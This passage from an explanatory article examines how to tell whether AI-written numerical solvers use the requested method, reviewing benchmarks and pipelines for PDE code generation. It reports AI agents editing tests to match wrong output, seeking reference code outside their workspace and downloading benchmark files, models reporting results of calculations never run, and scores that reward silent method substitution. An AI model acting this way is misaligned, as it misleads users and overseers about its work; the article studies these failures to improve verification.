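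Two Google models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3.7 Flash, first read each script, identified the equation, the numerical method and the physical behaviour, and judged whether the solution was physically valid. They could then take up to six actions, either changing and rerunning the program or analysing its output, before answering again. Each model ran at two reasoning levels.

The paper reports accuracy only for the validity judgment, so it doesn't show how often the models named the method correctly. With the higher reasoning setting, Gemini 3.7 judged validity correctly in 93% of cases from reading the code alone, and running it added 1.9 percentage points. Gemini 2.5 without reasoning gained 9.3 points from running the code. Running the code helped most where reading was weakest, at least for defects that often made the output blow up or oscillate. A substituted linear solver has no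 such effect on the output, so running the code would help only if the model measured iterations or time.

Misleading comments are the more worrying result when looking for a substitution, because an AI that swaps the method may well leave the requested method's name in a comment. When valid programs carried comments from another solver, Gemini 2.5 without reasoning accepted only 25% of them, even after running them. Gemini 3.7 was robust to such changes, but Berman and colleagues caution that the two models differ in too many ways to attribute this to reasoning alone. Removing the comments before asking a model to name the method is an easy precaution.

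A model could also reach the correct verdict after misreading the code. When Gemini 2.5 rejected invalid programs with reasoning switched on, 21% of its explanations contained a false claim about the code and 31% missed every real defect. For Gemini 3.7 at its higher setting, 3.2% contained a false claim, and every explanation identified at least one real defect. A stronger Gemini model graded the explanations, and a human expert who checked 20 of them agreed with the grader's main verdicts in at least 90% of cases. A user who relies on a model's reading can check it by asking for the lines that implement the method and comparing them with the textbook formula.

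*Autonomous Discovery of Wireless Communications Algorithms* (2026) describes a system that checks whether its AI workers' code implements the ideas assigned to them. The workers sometimes implement something else, and smaller models do so more often than GPT-5.5. A language model therefore reads each finished program and records "yes", "partial" or "no" for whether it follows the assigned idea, regardless of the program's score. Without this check, the system might discard a good idea because a program that never used it performed poorly.

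Mathematical analysis of the source code can give stronger evidence than a model's opinion. *Large language models for partial differential equation workflows* (2026), a survey, describes a partly automated chain of proof that connects a program's floating-point code to its discrete algorithm, and that algorithm to the differential equation. In the survey's example, a solver for the one-dimensional Poisson equation on a periodic domain, the analysis also bounds the discretization and rounding errors.

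## What have these tests found in solvers written by AI?

Reading the source code or counting iterations can show which method one program uses. Finding out how often AI systems replace a requested method requires running such checks on many AI-written programs. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 tested many AI-written solvers, but mainly for accuracy, so their failure rates combine different problems that need to be separated.

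Most of the larger studies use prompts that leave the method open, so substitution can't happen in them. A substitution occurs when, for example, a user asks for Crank-Nicolson to compute the temperature in the cooling slab and the AI system delivers forward Euler without saying so. The system may also write code for the wrong equation, such as one with the wrong condition at the ends, or choose a poor method when the user named none, such as forward Euler with a step above its stability limit. Neither of these errors is a substitution.

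### When the prompt names the method

The propofol study by Omote is an exception. ChatGPT, Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini and Grok wrote Python code for the Marsh model, which treats the body as three connected compartments and tracks the drug's movement between them. The simulated patient received one quick dose and an infusion over 120 minutes. Each AI wrote 20 programs with a free choice of time integrator and 20 for a prompt that required fourth-order Runge-Kutta with one-second steps, for a total of 200 programs.

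A substitution is possible only under the stricter prompt, which specifies both the method and the step size. For example, a program might call an adaptive library routine instead of taking the requested steps. Because the prompt specifies both, the comparison can't show which instruction caused any difference between the two sets of programs.

Omote wanted to know whether the code was accurate enough for target-controlled infusion, in which a pump uses such a model to set the dose. Accuracy is weak evidence of which integrator the code used here. With the Marsh model's published rate constants, the fastest-fading part of the concentration curve decays at about 0.3 per minute, so a one-second step is very short compared with the time that part takes to fade. Classical Runge-Kutta's error in that part never exceeds about two trillionths of the part's starting size, and even forward Euler's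 stays within 0.1%. A clinical standard looser than 0.1% would accept both, along with any adaptive routine with a reasonable tolerance.

A much longer step distinguishes the requested method from an adaptive routine. With a ten-minute step, the decay rate times the step is 2.99, just above classical Runge-Kutta's stability limit of about 2.79, so the part of the curve that should fade fastest instead grows by about 35% per step and reaches 36 times its starting size after two hours. An adaptive routine shortens its steps and still returns a sensible curve. If the source is available, counting calls is easier. Two hours contain 7,200 one-second steps, and classical Runge-Kutta should call the right-hand side four times per step, or 28,800 times in total.

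### Poor choices when the method is open

For *CodePDE*, Li, Marwah and colleagues (2025) asked 16 language models to write solvers for five kinds of equation, including Burgers' equation and the compressible Navier-Stokes equations. Their example prompt for Burgers' equation gives the equation, the domain, the starting and boundary conditions and the form of the function to write, but no numerical method. The models used finite differences, finite volumes and spectral methods in space, and forward Euler, Runge-Kutta and mixed implicit-explicit schemes in time. Some models kept to simple, robust solvers, while others tried a wider range of complex ones.

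On average, 41% of the programs ran without errors at the first attempt, and 84% did after the model had up to four rounds to revise the code using the error messages. Li and colleagues then compared the output with reference solutions and checked that results on successive grids moved closer together as the grid became finer. A stable forward Euler code passes this second check, a mesh study, as easily as a Crank-Nicolson code. They also recorded how fast each solver converged as the spatial resolution increased. This could reveal a lower-order formula in space, but it is a weak test of the time integrator because only the grid is refined.

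A poor choice of method can make a solver much less accurate without being a substitution. One of the five problems is a reaction-diffusion equation, in which a substance spreads and also grows at a rate that depends on its concentration. The growth part has an exact formula, so a good solver can use it and solve only the spreading part numerically. In *PDE-SHARP*, Fazliani and Udell (2025) built a system in which a language model analyses the equation before it writes any code. All 32 of the system's initial programs for this problem used the exact formula. When GPT-4o wrote the code, the final error was 0.0023, compared with 0.0199 for the CodePDE approach, whose programs usually solved the whole equation numerically. CodePDE's error was almost nine times as large, but its purely numerical programs did what the prompt asked.

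The same reasoning applies to the order of convergence. PDE-SHARP's analysis stage works out which time steps would be stable, then chooses the scheme itself. If one of its solvers is first order, that is a weak choice, or perhaps a cautious one, but it is a substitution only if the user asked for a higher order.

### A score that rewards changing the method

PDE-SHARP also shows how an accuracy score can lead a system to depart from its original method. After the system writes the initial programs, three language models acting as judges pick promising ones, receive the measured errors, propose changes and repeat the process.

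The exact solution of the advection equation is the starting profile, shifted. PDE-SHARP's programs began with this solution, but their errors stayed near 0.001, largely because of errors in the reference data. Those data came from PDEBench, a public collection of simulations that had used a finite-volume method. Li and colleagues' hand-written solver also used the exact solution and had an error of 0.00103.

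The judges responded to the persistent error by switching to second-order finite-volume schemes, which resembled the method used to generate the data. With DeepSeek-R1 as the programmer, the error fell to 0.00052. Without this feedback, the judges kept the exact approach. Fazliani and Udell present the switch as useful adaptation, which it may be when the prompt leaves the method open. But if a user had asked for the exact shift, the same feedback would have led the system to replace it with an approximation that scored better.

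Other systems record such decisions more clearly. The survey *Large language models for partial differential equation workflows* describes AutoPDE (2026), which explicitly lists its choices of discretization, linear solver and resolution, and can revise them after pilot runs. A user could compare that list with the request, but the comparison would be reliable only if the list matched the code.

### Why an accuracy threshold can't identify the method

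*PDEAgent-Bench* (2026) contains 645 problems from 11 families of equations. A model has to write a solver using one of three established finite-element libraries. Where possible, the benchmark checks the solver's answer against a manufactured solution whose formula is hidden. Otherwise it uses a numerical solution computed with more accurate settings as the reference.

A program passes if it takes at most three times as long as a calibration solver and its relative error is at most ten times the solver's or one part in a million, whichever is larger. On the main library, Gemini 3.1 Pro passed on 54.1% of the problems at the first attempt, Opus 4.7 on 47.8%, GPT-5.4 on 46.0% and DeepSeek V3.2 on 4.2%.

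The decay equation y′ = −y shows why a pass doesn't identify the method. Suppose the calibration solver uses Crank-Nicolson with 20 steps. Its error is 7.67 × 10⁻⁵, so the error limit is 7.67 × 10⁻⁴. BDF2 with 20 steps has an error of 2.94 × 10⁻⁴ and passes. Forward Euler fails with 20 steps, but the benchmark doesn't prescribe a time step, and with 250 steps its error is 7.4 × 10⁻⁴ and it passes. The time limit might not stop that program, because an explicit step usually takes less computation than an implicit one.

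A failure is also hard to interpret, because the requested method can fail on a coarse mesh and any method can fail with the wrong boundary condition. The hidden formulas would suffice for an order test, but the tester would have to set the mesh and the time step. In *PDEAgent-Bench*, the submitted program sets both.

Cai, Utkarsh and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Physics*, use a similar score as a training signal. They first trained three versions of the open model Qwen2.5-Coder on a collection of example solvers, then let the models write their own and rewarded the accurate ones. A program that crashes or returns unusable output earns nothing. For the others, the reward includes the factor

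$$e^{-E/0.05},$$

where E is the relative error. An error of 0.001 gives a factor of 0.980 and an error of 0.0001 gives 0.998, so a tenfold gain in accuracy hardly changes the reward. Another factor measures how closely the output satisfies the differential equation, compared with the reference solution.

On the eight families of equations used in training, the largest model's share of attempts with an error of at most 1% rose from 6% to 89%. Claude Sonnet 4.5, without this training, reached 24%, although 81% of its programs ran and returned valid output. Cai and colleagues note that their score doesn't depend on which method the program uses, which suits their prompts because they never name one. If the prompts did request a method, a model trained this way would get the same reward for an equally accurate program that used a different one.

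### Two half-steps of forward Euler

One of the programs that Cai and colleagues print shows how easily an AI-written solver could pass for a second-order one. It simulates a chemical that diffuses through porous ground and partly sticks to it. The model with 7 billion parameters wrote it, and its median error was 0.03%. Inside the time loop, this line appears twice in a row:

`u = u + 0.5 * dt * rhs(u)`

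Each time step therefore consists of two half-steps of forward Euler. At a glance, the two lines look like Heun's method or the explicit midpoint method, and counting calls to `rhs` wouldn't distinguish the three, because each makes two calls per step. The tester would have to record the value of `u` at each call rather than the time, because `rhs` doesn't take time as an input.

The program sets its time step to 0.15 times the square of the grid spacing, divided by the diffusion coefficient, so forward Euler would look second order under grid refinement, as it did on the cooling slab. To see first-order behaviour, the tester has to change the factor 0.15 and keep the grid fixed. The program would count as a substitution if the prompt had specified Heun's method, but it did not.

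### Programs that run but solve the wrong equations

The same program has an apparent fault unrelated to the order. According to Cai and colleagues, the concentration should have zero slope at the right-hand end. A program can impose this by giving the missing neighbour beyond the last grid point the same value as the last point. This program instead sets the missing value to the slope times the diffusion coefficient, which is at most 0.0015, so the value is usually close to zero. This pulls the concentration near that end towards zero instead of letting it level off.

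An error of 0.03% would be very unlikely if the hidden reference had used the stated condition, so the reference solver presumably uses the same formula as the program. If so, comparing the two can't detect the fault. Comparing the program with an exact solution that has zero slope at that end would expose the fault, because the error would stop shrinking as the grid became finer.

*Your Simulation Runs but Solves the Wrong Physics* measures how common such mismatches are in one software package, MOOSE. A MOOSE input file is a list of objects that each add a known term or boundary condition, so a program can reconstruct the equations from the file. The paper's benchmark, MooseBench, has 220 simulation tasks, each with an expert-written input file. The score is the weighted share of items that match the expert's file, including terms, boundary conditions, starting conditions, coefficients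 and the time scheme.

The table gives results for three models under two kinds of feedback: only error messages from MOOSE, or a list of mismatches between the model's file and the equations that a language model had extracted from the prompt. "Right equations" means a score of at least 0.85 against the expert's file, and all percentages are of the full 220 tasks.

| Model | Feedback | Ran | Ran, right equations | Ran, wrong equations |
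|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Error messages | 83.2% | 43.2% | 40.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Equation mismatches | 91.4% | 60.0% | 31.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | Error messages | 82.3% | 42.3% | 40.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | Equation mismatches | 86.8% | 56.8% | 30.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | Error messages | 74.1% | 35.0% | 39.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | Equation mismatches | 87.7% | 60.0% | 27.7% |

When the AI's only feedback was error messages, about half of the files that ran encoded the wrong equations. The definition of "ran" was loose, since a file also counted if MOOSE began solving before the first error or showed no error within two seconds. Although feedback about the equations helped, more than a quarter of all tasks still ended with a file that ran but was wrong.

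This check could reveal some substitutions that accuracy tests miss, because it reads the time scheme from the file. If the task called for Crank-Nicolson and the file selected backward Euler, the comparison would report the mismatch without running the simulation. But the overall score might hide it. If the time scheme carried a tenth of the total weight, a file with no other mismatch would score 0.90 and count as right. The percentages in the table also don't separate a wrong time scheme from a missing term, so they can't show how often the AI substituted a different method.

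The check also depends on MOOSE's fixed vocabulary of objects. The researchers tried the same idea on four other languages for differential equations, including those of FEniCS and FreeFEM. An ordinary Python program with its own loops has no such vocabulary, so the tester would have to work out the method from the arithmetic.

### An audit of 71 solvers

The most complete set of tests in these studies concerns training material, not the output of a model. Cai and colleagues collected 71 solvers for their eight families of equations, gave them a common interface and used them as examples for the models to learn from. They checked the collection in three ways:

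- Each solver ran on successively finer grids. The differences between grids had to shrink, and the observed order had to match the formal order of the scheme.
- Solvers ran on problems with manufactured solutions.
- Where PDEBench covered the same problem, the results had to agree with its published data.

The advection example shows a weakness of comparing against PDEBench, whose data have errors of their own. The manufactured solutions avoid this problem. For Burgers' equation, Cai and colleagues chose a constant plus a travelling sine wave as the solution and shrank the time step in proportion to the grid spacing. The table gives the orders and the errors with 256 grid points. SSPRK3 is a third-order Runge-Kutta method, and Rusanov's scheme is a simple shock-capturing method.

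| Solver | Formal order | Observed order | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lax-Friedrichs with SSPRK3 | 1 | 0.99 | 7.6 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Rusanov with SSPRK3 | 1 | 1.00 | 7.6 × 10⁻⁴ |
| MUSCL-Rusanov with SSPRK3 | 2 | 1.97 | 5.2 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Lax-Wendroff | 2 | 1.99 | 4.8 × 10⁻⁵ |
| MacCormack | 2 | 1.99 | 4.7 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Spectral | faster than any power | levelled off | 7.7 × 10⁻⁷ |

All six solvers behave as their names suggest. The results also indicate that this test could detect a swap in 11 of the 15 possible pairs, because the two solvers in each converge at different rates. In the other four pairs, both solvers have the same order of convergence. Swapping one of these pairs, Lax-Friedrichs and Rusanov, is harmless, because the bank uses a local version of Lax-Friedrichs that is normally another name for Rusanov's scheme. The other three pairs are combinations of MUSCL, Lax-Wendroff and MacCormack,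 whose errors differ by only 2% to 11%. To tell these three apart, a tester would need a precise prediction of the error, a problem with a jump or a comparison after one step.

The test gives less information about the time integrators in these names. With a first-order scheme in space, the observed order stays at one whether the program uses SSPRK3 or forward Euler. For the MUSCL solver, forward Euler would lower the order to one, but a second-order Runge-Kutta method would leave it at two.

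Cai and colleagues also tested their discretization for Darcy flow, the steady flow of a fluid through porous ground. The observed orders were 2.01, 2.00 and 2.00 on grids from 16 to 128 cells per side. All eight Darcy solvers in the collection share this discretization and differ only in how they solve the resulting linear equations, so the test confirms the discretization but not which method a solver uses on those equations.

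Several names in the collection don't match the methods that Cai and colleagues list beside them. The entry `geometric_multigrid_vcycle_fv` uses conjugate gradients, with direct elimination as a fallback. `weno5_rusanov_ssprk3_pos`, named after a fifth-order reconstruction called WENO, uses second-order MUSCL instead. `mac_projection_rk2`, whose name suggests a two-stage Runge-Kutta method, combines Crank-Nicolson with values from the previous step.

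The paper's own tables show these mismatches, but a user who chose a solver by its name would get a different method from the one named. Accuracy tests would miss the multigrid mismatch, as on the Poisson problem. The time-stepping entry would normally be second order under either description.

A test with a smooth manufactured solution could reveal that the WENO scheme is missing. With SSPRK3 and a time step proportional to the grid spacing, a correct WENO code should approach third order and a MUSCL code second order. However, Cai and colleagues report manufactured-solution results for Burgers' equation and Darcy flow, while this entry solves the shallow water equations. The shallow water problem in their collection starts with a dam break, and such a jump lowers the observed order of both schemes to about one.

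### An experiment with planted substitutions

None of these studies deliberately substituted methods in otherwise correct programs and ran the full set of tests on them. Salari and Knupp did something similar with coding mistakes, and the solver collection would make the equivalent experiment for methods fairly easy. It contains 18 solvers for Burgers' equation with the same interface, so one person could name a method and deliver another, and a second person could use the tests to judge which requests had been met. The collection allows 306 pairings of a requested solver with a different delivered one. The organisers would first have to check that each solver's code matches its name, and leave out pairs such as Lax-Friedrichs and Rusanov that are the same method under two names.

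## Can an AI be trusted to verify its own solver?

In an experiment with planted substitutions, one person would deliver the code and another would test it. A user can easily ask the AI that wrote the solver to test it instead. The AI then picks the manufactured solution, states the expected order, runs the refinement and writes the report. This makes the verification circular, because an AI that misread the request can repeat the mistake in the test that should catch it.

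Suppose the user asks for a Crank-Nicolson simulation of the cooling slab with α = 0.1, and the AI misreads the value as 0.01. For the manufactured solution eᵗ sin πx, the correct source term is (1 + 0.1π²)eᵗ sin πx. If the AI derives the source term from its misreading, it uses 0.01 there too, and the two mistakes cancel. The code converges to eᵗ sin πx at second order and passes the test. With a source term derived from the request, the same code would give a peak of 4.18 at t = 1 instead of 2.72, and refining the grid would not remove the error.

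A substituted method can go undetected in the same way if the AI takes the expected order from the file it wrote instead of from the request. If a user asks for "a second-order scheme", the AI might also assume the phrase refers only to space and write a test that refines only the grid.

Roache lists five stages at which mistakes can enter when someone benchmarks a code: writing the program, writing its instructions, setting up the problem, defining and coding the test case, and interpreting the results. He assigns the first two to the program's author and the other three to its user. An AI that verifies its own solver may handle all five stages.

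### What "strange coding" assumes

Roache's remark that only "some strange coding" could nullify a grid convergence test depends on what kind of programmer wrote the code. His example is an innocent one, a limit on a parameter's range that the test never reaches. He would trust a code builder's results "if presented in full", because fraud is not usually the issue. He uses the word confirmation for calculations that someone else runs independently. He seems to assume that the programmer makes mistakes but knows which method the program should use, and has no reason to make it behave differently in tests.

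Strange coding is easy to write, however. A program that contains the formula for the manufactured solution could return that formula plus 0.1Δt². The tester would observe an order of exactly two, although the program never solved the equation. Strange coding can also occur without any intent to deceive. A program might use Crank-Nicolson but fall back on forward Euler whenever the linear solver fails. It would pass the test on a small, smooth problem and use forward Euler on the real one.

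Machine-written code was part of this method from the start, and Roache attributes the Fortran that Macsyma generated to "artificial intelligence methods". But the researchers, not Macsyma, chose the solution to test against and knew which order of accuracy to expect.

### Writing code and writing tests

Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune (2026) measured the two skills separately in *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models*. They gave 15 language models 17 finite-element tasks, such as the bending of thin plates and the vibration of solids, and ran each task five times. Several task descriptions specify the method, for example Newmark integration for the time steps or Newton-Raphson iteration for nonlinear equations.

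In one part of the study, the models wrote the requested function without running it. The function counted as correct if its outputs matched those of a reference implementation. In the other part, the models wrote tests. A test succeeded only if it accepted the reference implementation and rejected every faulty version assigned to it. The models saw neither the reference nor the faulty versions.

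| Model | Correct code | Successful tests |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.1% | 49.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 82.4% | 82.6% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 82.4% | 53.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 52.9% | 34.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 32.9% | 36.5% |

Claude Fable 5.1, the best model at writing code, was therefore mediocre at writing tests. On the thin-plate task with all helper functions supplied, it wrote correct code in all five trials, but none of its tests succeeded. The score doesn't show whether the tests rejected correct code or accepted faulty code. The two columns are also scored differently, so the change in ranking is more informative than the gap between 87.1% and 49.9%.

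Comparing the output with a reference should catch some substitutions. In the three-dimensional Newmark tasks, the prompt fixes the time step and requires the displacement at every step, so a different time integrator would change the output. Replacing Newton-Raphson with another iterative method would normally lead to the same displacements and pass. The study doesn't count substitutions separately from other failures.

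### What the agents' own checks missed

Six of the models also worked as agents, which could run and revise their code before submitting it. The agents completed 926 submissions, and 249 (27%) failed the comparison with the reference. They had done some checking in all 249 cases. Hamdi and colleagues used three language models to classify the weaknesses in these checks, and a fourth to settle disagreements. A submission could have more than one weakness.

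| Weakness | Share of the 249 | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Too few situations tested | 73.1% | A solver tested only on a unit cube failed on a distorted mesh |
| General checks taken as proof | 70.3% | An agent took a symmetric stiffness matrix as confirmation of the whole formulation |
| Same mistake in code and test | 28.5% | An agent misread a material parameter and used the misreading in both |
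| Test changed to fit the output | 12.0% | An agent replaced a correct expected stress with one that matched its wrong result |
| Code changed after the last test | 6.0% | An untested revision produced negative accumulated plastic strain |
| Tolerance too loose | 4.4% | The tolerance exceeded the expected displacement, so an output of zero would pass |

The third row shows the circularity seen in the slab example. The agent's tests passed, but the code failed four of the five benchmark checks. An AI would be changing a test to fit the output if it measured an order of one and then lowered the expected order from two to one. General checks are especially weak for identifying which method the code uses, because many methods give a symmetric matrix or a smooth, decaying curve.

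These percentages describe only failed submissions. The correct ones may have had equally thin tests, so the study doesn't show how many failures better tests would have prevented. The classification is also uncertain, because the three models' labels differed on at least one item in 145 of the 249 cases.

### A separate tester

Hamdi and colleagues then divided the work between GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. One wrote the code, and the other wrote tests from the task description. The tester could run a compiled version of the program but could not see the source. The coder received written comments and the names of failed tests, but not the tests themselves. Only the tester could approve a submission.

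In one exchange, Fable's first solver for a rubber-like material matched an exact solution for uniform stretching to about 10⁻¹¹ but failed Astra's tests with other loads and meshes, which led Fable to correct one formula. Astra then moved the whole boundary by the same amount, which should have moved every interior point equally but didn't. Fable traced this to a wrong derivative, and the third version passed all 27 of Astra's tests as well as the benchmark.

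With Astra as coder and Fable as tester, 92.9% of trials produced correct code, compared with 82.4% for Astra alone and 87.1% for Fable alone. The estimated chance that three attempts would all succeed was 88.8%, compared with 68.8% and 79.4%. But the models working alone wrote their code in one go without running it, so some of the gain may come from running and revising the code. Hamdi and colleagues call for a comparison with single agents given the same computing budget.

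Separate testers also missed some errors, approving 16 wrong programs out of 170 across both pairings. A tester that reads the same description can misread it in the same way, just as separately written programs sometimes share a misreading.

### The Judge Agent

Yang (2026), in *A Judge Agent Closes the Reliability Gap in AI-Generated Scientific Simulation*, reports a much larger improvement from automatic checking. In this pipeline, a Plan Agent turns a plain-language request into a written specification, and an Execute Agent writes and runs the solver. Between the two, a Judge Agent checks the units, the boundary and starting conditions, the type of problem, the computing resources needed, and well-posedness, which means that the problem has exactly one solution and that small changes in the data change it only slightly. The well-posedness check also covers whether the planned scheme is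 stable and converges. After the run, the Judge checks the result for conservation, symmetry, physical limits and how well it satisfies the equations.

Yang reports results for 134 cases: 12 problems used to develop the Judge, 50 designed to provoke failures, and 72 blinded tasks from 12 outside scientists. Without the Judge, 56 of the 134 cases (42%) ended in silent failure. The checks before the run reduced this to eight, and the audit reduced it to two (1.5%). On the blinded tasks, the pipeline succeeded in 64 cases (89%, with a 95% confidence interval from 80% to 95%), compared with 38 (53%) without the Judge.

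In this study, a silent failure is a result that looks right but differs from an expert's answer by more than the tolerance for its field. The outside scientists supplied those answers and evaluated the results, and an independent coordinator collected the tasks. The protocol, which defined what counted as correct, was final about three weeks before the first run. Yang, the paper's only author, founded the company that develops the pipeline, a conflict of interest disclosed in the paper.

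Rejected tasks don't count as silent failures, so a Judge that rejected everything would have a silent-failure rate of zero. The success rate on the blinded tasks is therefore better evidence. The Judge rejected five of the 72, and three of those rejections were correct because the tasks were ill-posed.

The counts behind the headline figures are also hard to reconcile. The paper's list of provocative problems shows three that the audit missed, not two. Without the Judge, the pipeline got five of the 12 development problems and 34 of the 72 blinded tasks wrong. For the total to be 56, it would have to have failed on 17 of the 50 provocative problems (34%), a lower rate than the 47% on the blinded tasks, which were ordinary research problems. The main text gives the default model as Claude Sonnet 4.6, while the supplement gives the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These discrepancies don't refute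 the improvement on the blinded tasks, but they make the 1.5% figure less reliable.

None of these figures show whether the code used a requested method. The specification has six required fields: the domain, the equations, the boundary conditions, the starting conditions, the quantities to report and the tolerance. None of these is for a numerical method. The format allows extra sections, but Yang describes no check that compares a method named there with the code. On a combustion problem, the Judge rejected explicit fourth-order Runge-Kutta because the equations were too stiff, and the pipeline used a backward differentiation method instead. That was sensible because the user hadn't specified a method. If the user had asked for Runge-Kutta, the Judge would have caused a substitution, and the score would still have counted an accurate result as a success.

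The check on convergence is also weaker than an order test. It happens before any code runs, so it concerns the planned scheme's order in theory, not the order of the program. For a single calculation, Yang's rule for the step size is in effect

$$h \le \left(\frac{\varepsilon}{C}\right)^{1/q},$$

where ε is the tolerance and C and q are the error constant and order of the planned scheme. For Crank-Nicolson on y′ = −y with a tolerance of 10⁻⁴, the rule gives 18 steps, and the error is then about 9.5 × 10⁻⁵. If the code uses forward Euler with the same 18 steps, the error is 0.0105, more than 100 times the tolerance. The later audit might miss this, because forward Euler's curve is also positive, smooth and decaying.

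### A solver that grades itself

*AutoNumerics* (Du, Sun and Yang, 2026) describes another pipeline with its own verification step. The pipeline proposes ten numerical schemes for a problem, writes programs for the five most promising and keeps the best. If the problem has an explicit exact solution, the pipeline measures the error directly. This check exposed two clear failures among 24 test problems, with relative errors of 61% and 98%.

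If no exact solution exists, the pipeline relies on the residual, which is the amount by which the computed solution fails to satisfy the differential equation. The generated solver has to calculate and return this number itself, so the check depends on the code being tested.

The decay equation shows how misleading a residual can be. Forward Euler's values satisfy

$$\frac{y_{n+1} - y_n}{h} + y_n = 0$$

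exactly, apart from rounding. A forward Euler program that uses this formula for its residual will report almost zero at any step size, even though its error at t = 1 with ten steps is 0.0192. A tester who asked for Crank-Nicolson should replace the second yₙ with the average of yₙ and yₙ₊₁. With h = 0.1, the residual is then 5% of yₙ, and the substitution is obvious.

Something similar may explain one of Du and colleagues' results. They report a relative residual of 9 × 10⁻¹⁴ from a finite-difference scheme for Burgers' equation with viscosity. A finite-difference solution rarely satisfies the differential equation itself that closely, but it can easily satisfy its own discretized equations to that accuracy.

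The pipeline chooses the method itself, so it isn't replacing one the user requested, but the paper shows how a report can name the wrong method. In a detailed example of two-dimensional advection, the first-ranked plan used fourth-order Runge-Kutta and had a residual of 0.002. The pipeline selected a different time integrator, ETDRK4, which had a residual of 8 × 10⁻¹⁵, but a summary table lists Runge-Kutta as the selected scheme for two-dimensional advection. The table may describe another run or the original plan, but a user who relied on it could be wrong about which integrator produced the result. Du and colleagues acknowledge that the generated code has no formal guarantee of convergence or stability.

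### Keeping the test independent

The easiest safeguard is to write down the requested method's expected order of accuracy before the AI writes any code. For the slab, the note could read "Crank-Nicolson, second order in time, fixed grid, runs with 40, 80 and 160 time steps." The AI then can't lower the expected order to match its result without someone noticing. The note should specify whether to refine the time step, the grid spacing or both, because forward Euler looks second order in the grid spacing when the time step shrinks with the square of that spacing.

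The tester should also hide the manufactured solution from the solver's author. An author who doesn't know the formula can't build it into the program or tune the program to it. AI agents do look for such material. In preliminary runs of the finite-element study, some tried to find the reference code outside their workspace, so Hamdi and colleagues isolated the agents from that code. Agents with internet access later downloaded files from the public repository of the earlier benchmark. The solver's author needs to know only that the program must accept a source term and boundary values, which the tester can supply when the program runs.

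It is safer still to draw the solution's parameters at random after the code is finished, because the program then can't already contain the answer to the test. Random values also expose mistakes that round numbers hide. Roache mentions programs that gave correct results only when certain parameters were whole numbers, because declarations for real-valued variables were missing.

For the slab, the tester could replace eᵗ sin πx with eᵃᵗ sin πx and draw a between 0.5 and 2, a range that keeps to the usual rules for choosing a manufactured solution. The size of the expected error then changes with a. With the source adjusted to remove the spatial error, Crank-Nicolson's error at the peak at t = 1 is approximately

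$$\frac{a^3\,\Delta t^2}{12}\cdot\frac{e^{a} - e^{-\lambda}}{a + \lambda},$$

where λ = 0.985 is the rate at which the sine curve decays on a grid of 20 intervals. With 80 steps, this gives 1.54 × 10⁻⁵ for a = 1 and 5.1 × 10⁻⁵ for a = 1.37. The second value is close to the 6.06 × 10⁻⁵ that BDF2 gives for a = 1. A tester who forgot to recalculate the prediction could therefore mistake a correct Crank-Nicolson program for BDF2.

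Someone other than the solver's author should run the refinement on the file the user will use. Language models have reported results from calculations they never ran, and a rerun would expose that. It would also catch changes made after the last test, as in 15 of the failed submissions in the finite-element study. A short script that calls the program at several step sizes is enough. A second AI can write the script, but a person should check the script's expected order against the request.

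Finally, the tester should keep the raw errors, with their signs and step sizes, because the order alone can mislead even when it is accurate. Forward Euler showed an order of two on the slab's fixed grid, and a report that gave only that figure would appear to confirm Crank-Nicolson. With the raw errors from all the runs, a reader can take the differences between them and find the first-order behaviour.
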